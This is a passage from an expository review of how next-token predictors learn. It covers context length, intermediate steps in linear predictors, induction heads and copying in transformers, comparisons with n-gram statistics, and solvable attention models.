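Kavian and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on children's stories with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered both the training and the test loss, but the training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. They did the same with hourly temperature readings from an electrical transformer. The test loss fell from 0.82 with 2 readings to 0.73 with about 32 and then rose slightly, while the gap grew from 0.07 to about 0.17. A separate analysis found no reliable benefit from more than 24 hours of history. A longer context can therefore widen the gap and still improve predictions, as long as the extra context is informative. The results are consistent with the direction of the bound, but Kavian and colleagues do not present them as a test of its exact form.

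### Writing out the intermediate steps

A model's own output can also help it, because the model can use that output to store intermediate results. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves that storing results this way makes even linear predictors very powerful. His features record only which token is at each position, every output position has its own weights, and the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

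No linear classifier can directly tell whether exactly one of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1. But a linear predictor can do it by first writing a token a, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive, meaning that both bits are 1. Its next token, the answer, is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a − 0.5 is positive. Each step is linear, but picking the highest logit in between adds the non-linearity that a single linear step lacks.

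The general proof works the same way. A threshold gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs is above some value, and a circuit of these gates can compute anything a computer can. The predictor writes the output of each gate as one token. If a program runs for a reasonable number of steps, the circuit and the text are also of reasonable size.

Learning is also easy, because the training text contains the correct output of every gate, so each position becomes an ordinary linear classification problem. If the error rate at each position is 1/T per cent, at most 1 per cent of texts of T tokens will contain an error. The crude estimate used the same arithmetic, but here some linear predictor gets every token right, so enough data can make the error rate as low as necessary.

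However, someone has to supply the intermediate steps, and to write them they must already know how to compute the answer. Malach acknowledges that the difficulty of learning has not disappeared, and he measures part of it by the number of intermediate tokens. One of his examples is learning to predict whether the sum of an unknown subset of n bits is odd or even. From inputs and answers alone, gradient-based methods need a number of training steps that grows exponentially with n. With roughly log n well-chosen intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently by imitating the steps it is given, but this does not show that it could discover them.

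In 2023, Malach also trained a nearly linear language model on TinyStories. It had 162 million weights and a context of 64 tokens, and its logits were a linear function of the input vectors, with no attention. GPT-4 gave its stories an average of 6.3 out of 10 for grammar and 5.2 for plot, compared with 6.9 and 5.6 for a transformer with about 1 million weights and 8.0 and 6.9 for one with 33 million. The grammar was often fine, but the stories lost coherence. After deciding to take a nap, one character "put a blanket on the ground and started to cry". The model had over a hundred times as many weights as the smaller transformer but scored slightly lower, so models with attention need far fewer weights to perform as well, even if attention isn't essential for simple text.

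In a separate test, a non-linear network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4 at the time. Much of this success is due to the data, because the training text spelled out the steps of long multiplication and the vocabulary had a special token for each pair of digits to be multiplied.

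### Where the features come from

An autoregressive linear model's accuracy can depend entirely on its features. If one feature is the logarithm of each token's true probability, a single weight of 1 gives a perfect model. In the graph experiments, a linear model with a feature marking the node that the difficult rule selects would need only one weight to choose correctly, and would learn it from a few examples. The transformers had to construct such a feature themselves, and failed with 512,000 examples.

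The theorems on length therefore describe how well a model can learn to use features it already has. They do not establish which features a transformer will learn, how much text it needs to learn them, or whether learning them is harder in longer texts. When the features are trainable, the loss is no longer convex, so the results on gradient descent do not apply. Chen and colleagues' general theorem on coverage does allow trainable features, but it assumes that training finds the best fit. Kavian and colleagues prove a bound for a predictor with one trainable attention layer, but it limits only the gap between training and test performance, which is also small for a model that learns nothing useful.

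## Copying from the context, which a fixed table cannot do

Some of the patterns most useful for predicting a text occur only in that text. If a story introduces a character called Marlo Quint, a reader who sees "Marlo" again expects "Quint" to follow, even if no other text contains that name. Transformers learn to make the same prediction, but a table of contexts that was fixed in advance cannot.

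With V = 50,000, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ contexts of three tokens. A training text of 10 trillion tokens could contain at most 8 per cent of them, even if none occurred twice. After a context that never occurred in training, the one-hot model still gives all 50,000 tokens the same probability.

Builders of n-gram models handle this with backoff. If the training text doesn't contain the last three tokens in that order, the program looks up the last two, and if those are missing too, the last one. This always gives some prediction, but after "Marlo" it gives whatever followed that name in the training text. A bigger table would not help, because the pair "Marlo Quint" is new.

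### How attention works

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the text. At the start, the vector xₜ at position t is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. An attention head then lets each position draw on earlier ones. It scores every position s up to t, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

aₛ = exp(xₛ · A xₜ) / Σᵣ exp(xᵣ · A xₜ)

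The head averages the vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a second matrix O, and adds the result to xₜ:

xₜ ← xₜ + O Σₛ aₛ xₛ

This is the same softmax as in the last layer, applied to positions instead of tokens. If one position out of 256 scores 1 higher than the rest, its weight is about 0.01, but if it scores 10 higher, its weight is 0.99. The matrices A and O stay the same after training, but the positions they select depend on the text, so one head can copy different words in different texts. A layer usually has several heads, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The last layer's output at position t is the context vector h.

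### Pairs that change from one sequence to the next

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed a task that needs both a table and copying. Each sequence is 256 tokens long, and each token is one of 65 characters. Most characters follow a bigram table taken from Shakespeare's text. A few characters are triggers. The same character always follows a given trigger within a sequence, but the researchers drew that character anew for each sequence. For example, "b" might follow every "a" in one sequence, and "s" might in the next. A model can't predict what follows a trigger the first time it appears, but after that it can copy the character from earlier in the sequence.

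A bigram table averages over all sequences. If the triggers stay the same and their partners are equally likely to be any character, the table learns that all 65 characters are equally likely after a trigger such as "a". It is right once in 65 attempts and has a loss of log 65 ≈ 4.17, although a loss of zero is possible. More training data would not change these averages.

A one-layer transformer predicted the partner correctly about 55 per cent of the time after its first appearance. At the second "a", an attention head can easily find the first "a", but the prediction depends on the character after it, "b". The vector at "b" contains only that character and its position, not the "a" before it. A head can still favour characters that are unusually common in the sequence, which may explain the model's partial success.

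A transformer with two layers was right over 99 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the triggers also changed between sequences. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to copy reliably. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough to match patterns of any fixed length, not only single tokens.

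### How two layers copy a token

Suppose the text contains "a b" and later "a" again. In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the previous one. At "b", this head adds a transformed copy of the vector for "a", so the vector at "b" also records that "a" came before it. In the second layer, a head at the last "a" attends to "b" because of this record and raises the logit of "b". This second head is called an induction head, and researchers have found induction heads in many language models.

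Bietti and colleagues wrote down matrices that do this. Let eₖ be the vector for token k, rₖ the transformed copy that marks k as the previous token, pₜ the vector for position t, and wₖ the row of W for token k. Then

A₁ = Σₜ pₜ₋₁ pₜᵀ makes the first head attend to the previous position,

A₂ = Σₖ rₖ eₖᵀ makes the second head look for positions that come after the current token, and

O₂ = Σₖ wₖ eₖᵀ turns the token it finds into a higher logit.

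Multiplying A₂ by the vector for "a", for example, gives roughly the record "after a", because random vectors in many dimensions hardly overlap. Each matrix is therefore a list of pairs, stored in the same way as the contexts in Zucchet and colleagues' hand-made weight matrix. (To make the attention weights sharp, A₁ and A₂ also need a large scale factor.)

The ordinary character pairs fit into the feed-forward layer. With q(j | i) for the general frequency of j after i, its matrix can be

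F = Σᵢ Σⱼ log q(j | i) wⱼ eᵢᵀ

This is the linear softmax classifier with the current token as its context. The small transformer therefore contains a bigram model and adds the copying mechanism's output to the bigram logits.

The two parts can give different predictions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that the stored log-probabilities and the copying signal can differ greatly in scale. A successor with a general probability of one in a million starts with a logit 13.8 lower than a successor with probability 1, and copying has to make up this difference. When the triggers changed between sequences, Bietti and colleagues' trained model usually relied on the induction head, but when the copied character was also a common successor in general, the model tended to rely on the bigram statistics.

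### Which parts train first

To follow each part separately, Bietti and colleagues froze the token and position vectors at random values and trained only A₁, A₂, O₂ and F. The model learned the general character pairs quickly and the copying mechanism more slowly.

The copying mechanism formed backwards from the output. At first the attention weights are nearly equal, so the second layer receives an average of all characters so far. The trigger's partner is always among them, but other characters may not be, so O₂ can learn to raise the logits of the characters it receives. Focusing the attention on "b" lowers the loss only once O₂ turns "b" into a higher logit. When the researchers froze O₂ for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing during those steps. It was also easier to learn the second layer's matching before the first layer's than the reverse. Bietti and colleagues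 prove that three gradient steps, on O₂, A₂ and A₁ in that order, can produce the whole mechanism in a simplified setting with unlimited data.

Copying also took longer to learn when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare characters, or when they changed between sequences.

In January 2026, Im, Oh and colleagues, in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived a similar order for transformers trained on natural text, with all weights training at once. Their model has attention layers but no feed-forward ones, and each token has its own coordinate, so d = V. Starting from very small weights, after s steps of size η the output matrix is approximately sη B, where the entry of B for token j after token i is

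fᵢ (q(j | i) − 1/V)

The gradient formula for one-hot contexts gives this result at the first step, when every token has probability 1/V, so the transformer starts out as a bigram model.

The other matrices grow from two more statistics. One measures which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token, such as "pond" before "fish". The other measures which tokens can replace each other because they follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad". The matrix O in each attention layer grows as (sη)²/2 and the matrix A roughly as (sη)⁴/8, each multiplied by a combination of these statistics. At sη = 0.02, the three factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002, so the attention weights grow much more slowly.

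For a three-layer model and texts of 200 tokens, the theorem covers only about the first five steps at a step size of 0.005. In practice, the formulas stayed accurate for much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a step size of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 throughout 100 passes over the data. With steps ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A loss of 5.35 is still a poor fit, equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words.

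Pythia-1.4B, a full language model with feed-forward layers, also matched the predicted statistics closely early in training. Its weights later drifted away from them, starting with the layers closest to the input. Because Pythia's vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, Im and colleagues could compare only which tokens the model treats as similar, not the weights themselves.

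### How closely trained models match counts

A transformer that starts as a bigram model may later move away from counting. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared a transformer with 160 million weights to rules based on counts in its training text, a set of children's stories. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and can keep a token, skip it or replace it with a wildcard. For "the tired dog", one rule replaces "tired" with a wildcard and looks up what followed "the", any word and "dog" in the training text. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most likely token.

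| Tokens of context | One table with backoff | Best rule without gaps | Best of all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 65.6% | 78.0% |

Nguyen chose each rule from 378 candidates after seeing the transformer's prediction. Rules chosen this way agreed with the transformer 78 per cent of the time, and with a larger model trained on Wikipedia 68 per cent of the time. The single table with backoff, which makes its prediction without seeing the transformer's, agreed with the transformer only 57 per cent of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

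Nguyen also found that the transformer first moved closer to rules with up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, while it kept getting closer to rules with six or seven. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, confirmed this pattern in 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared each model's log-probabilities with n-gram estimates for about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. Mamba and RWKV, which do not use a transformer's attention, went through the same sequence, so it does not depend on attention.

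Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, five-word counts and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. These three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation, but only early in training, when the models had learned little more than word frequencies. The share later fell to little more than half in the largest models. Even this overlap does not show that the models look up counts, because any two good predictors of the same language will agree to some extent.

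In October 2026, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* reported that the attention profile of Pythia-410M was almost uncorrelated with the average profile of four other models until Pythia's loss fell below that of a bigram model. The correlation then rose to 0.84 by the end of training. This evidence comes from one training run and 60 short passages.

Some developers now give transformers the counts directly. *The COUNT* (2026) attaches tables of sequences of up to six tokens to transformers with as many as a billion weights.

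### What fixed contexts leave out

**Learned context vectors.** The linear models with fixed vectors assume that the representation of a context never changes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it changes during training in OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The measure is the effective number of dimensions that the context vectors use, calculated as the exponential of an entropy, like the effective support size but for directions instead of tokens. This number fell sharply at the start of training, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank again, while the loss fell steadily.

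In the Pythia models, agreement with n-gram counts peaked near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about that time and improved mostly during the later contraction. Earlier research had found that TriviaQA requires longer contexts, and Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' use of them. But the questions also test whether a model has stored the facts, so the improvement may have other causes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mostly correlations.

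A linear softmax classifier can reproduce the expansion and contraction if gradient descent also trains its context vectors. Li and colleagues found that this requires unequal token frequencies and fewer dimensions than tokens. The classifier first separates the common tokens, using more and more dimensions, and then fits the rare ones into directions already in use. Because the classifier has no attention, these phases alone are not evidence that a model has begun to use longer contexts.

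Fixed context vectors share information between similar contexts only in the ways their designer built in. In Nguyen's comparison, skipping tokens and using wildcards raised agreement with the transformer at seven tokens of context from 65.6 to 78.0 per cent, which suggests that the transformer treats many different contexts alike. The transformer also made consistent predictions for some contexts that were rare in the training text. When five training runs on reshuffled data gave similar predictions for a context, counts of what followed some shorter part of it usually came close to them.

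Transformers can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which every sequence came from a new, randomly chosen bigram table. The transformers learned to build a bigram table from the prompt in three stages. They first treated all symbols as equally likely, then predicted the symbols that were common in the current sequence, and finally used its pair counts.

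Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads are its main source. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt found that different heads contribute most to performance when a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task. Simple copying probably explains why the two OLMo-2 models agreed closely on some rare contexts.

**Abrupt changes.** With fixed context vectors the loss is convex, which rules out a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. On a convex loss this length can only shrink along the way, so progress can only slow down. (Accuracy can still jump when the right token's logit overtakes another.)

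Copying depends on several matrices at once, so the loss can drop suddenly. Suppose the copying signal is the product of two weights, a and b, that both start at 0.01. While the product is small, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. They therefore take as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1. Halfway through this training time, the signal is only 0.01, and it grows a hundredfold in the second half.

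Such drops do occur. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers suddenly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on a task that required learning from the context, just as induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the same event in models trained on web text, mostly a two-layer transformer with 50 million weights. With B texts of C tokens in each batch, induction heads began to form after about

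574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

steps, regardless of the model's size. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 texts per batch, it gives fewer steps, about 780, but more tokens, about 410 million.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are a count of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The effect of repetition is more informative. The heads became stronger when more of the training texts contained repeated word pairs, and did not form when only 30 per cent of the texts contained such pairs or when contexts had 16 tokens or fewer.

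Changes in ability can also depend on what the training text contains. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes three phases in how models learn to compare two entities. Controlled experiments that varied the training data showed that its composition determines which phases appear and when. The paper also reports the same phases in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights.

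### Attention models that remain solvable

Some models with attention are still simple enough to analyze mathematically. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that when a simplified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of the space of all weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time until it formed grew with the square of the context length.

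In Aoyama and colleagues' runs on web text, by contrast, longer contexts led to induction heads in fewer steps. They suspect this is because the model is trained on more tokens in each step. More repeated word pairs made the heads stronger but had no significant effect on when they began to form. The small model is therefore a better guide to how a head forms than to when one will form in a real model.

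Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, simplify the task of Bietti and colleagues further. They add a vector for the previous token to each position's input, which does the job of the first layer, so one attention layer is enough. They also restrict the attention matrix to a single number λ for each trigger, the strength with which the head looks for it. If the trigger and its partner have occurred together C times in the text, the probability of the partner is

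e^(Cλ) / (e^(Cλ) + V − 1)

This is the formula for a one-hot context with one right answer and a logit gap of Cλ. With gradient steps of fixed length, λ grows steadily and the loss falls exponentially. The head copies whatever came after the trigger, so, unlike a fixed table, it can predict tokens that were never the answer during training. For V = 50,000 and a single earlier occurrence, the probability of such a token passes one half once λ reaches log V ≈ 10.8.

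The solution depends on the restrictions. All the token and previous-token vectors must be at right angles to one another, which requires twice as many dimensions as there are tokens. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang construct a case in which training the whole attention matrix by gradient descent leaves it pointing in a different direction from the simple solution, with a cosine similarity of only 0.58 between the two.

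*Exact theory of next-token prediction* (An and Huang, December 2026) solves a one-layer model whose attention scores do not go through a softmax. The model learns D weights from P examples, each with a context of N tokens. Each example supplies N equations for the weights, so the data determine them once PN reaches D, and a longer context can substitute for more examples. If the data contain noise and training fits them exactly, the test error peaks at PN = D, because the model then has just enough weights to fit the noise, and falls again with more data.

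To get this exact solution, An and Huang replaced tokens with lists of random numbers and the cross-entropy loss with squared error. Their model has attention but, unlike even the simplest one-hot model, it has no vocabulary and no next-token probabilities.
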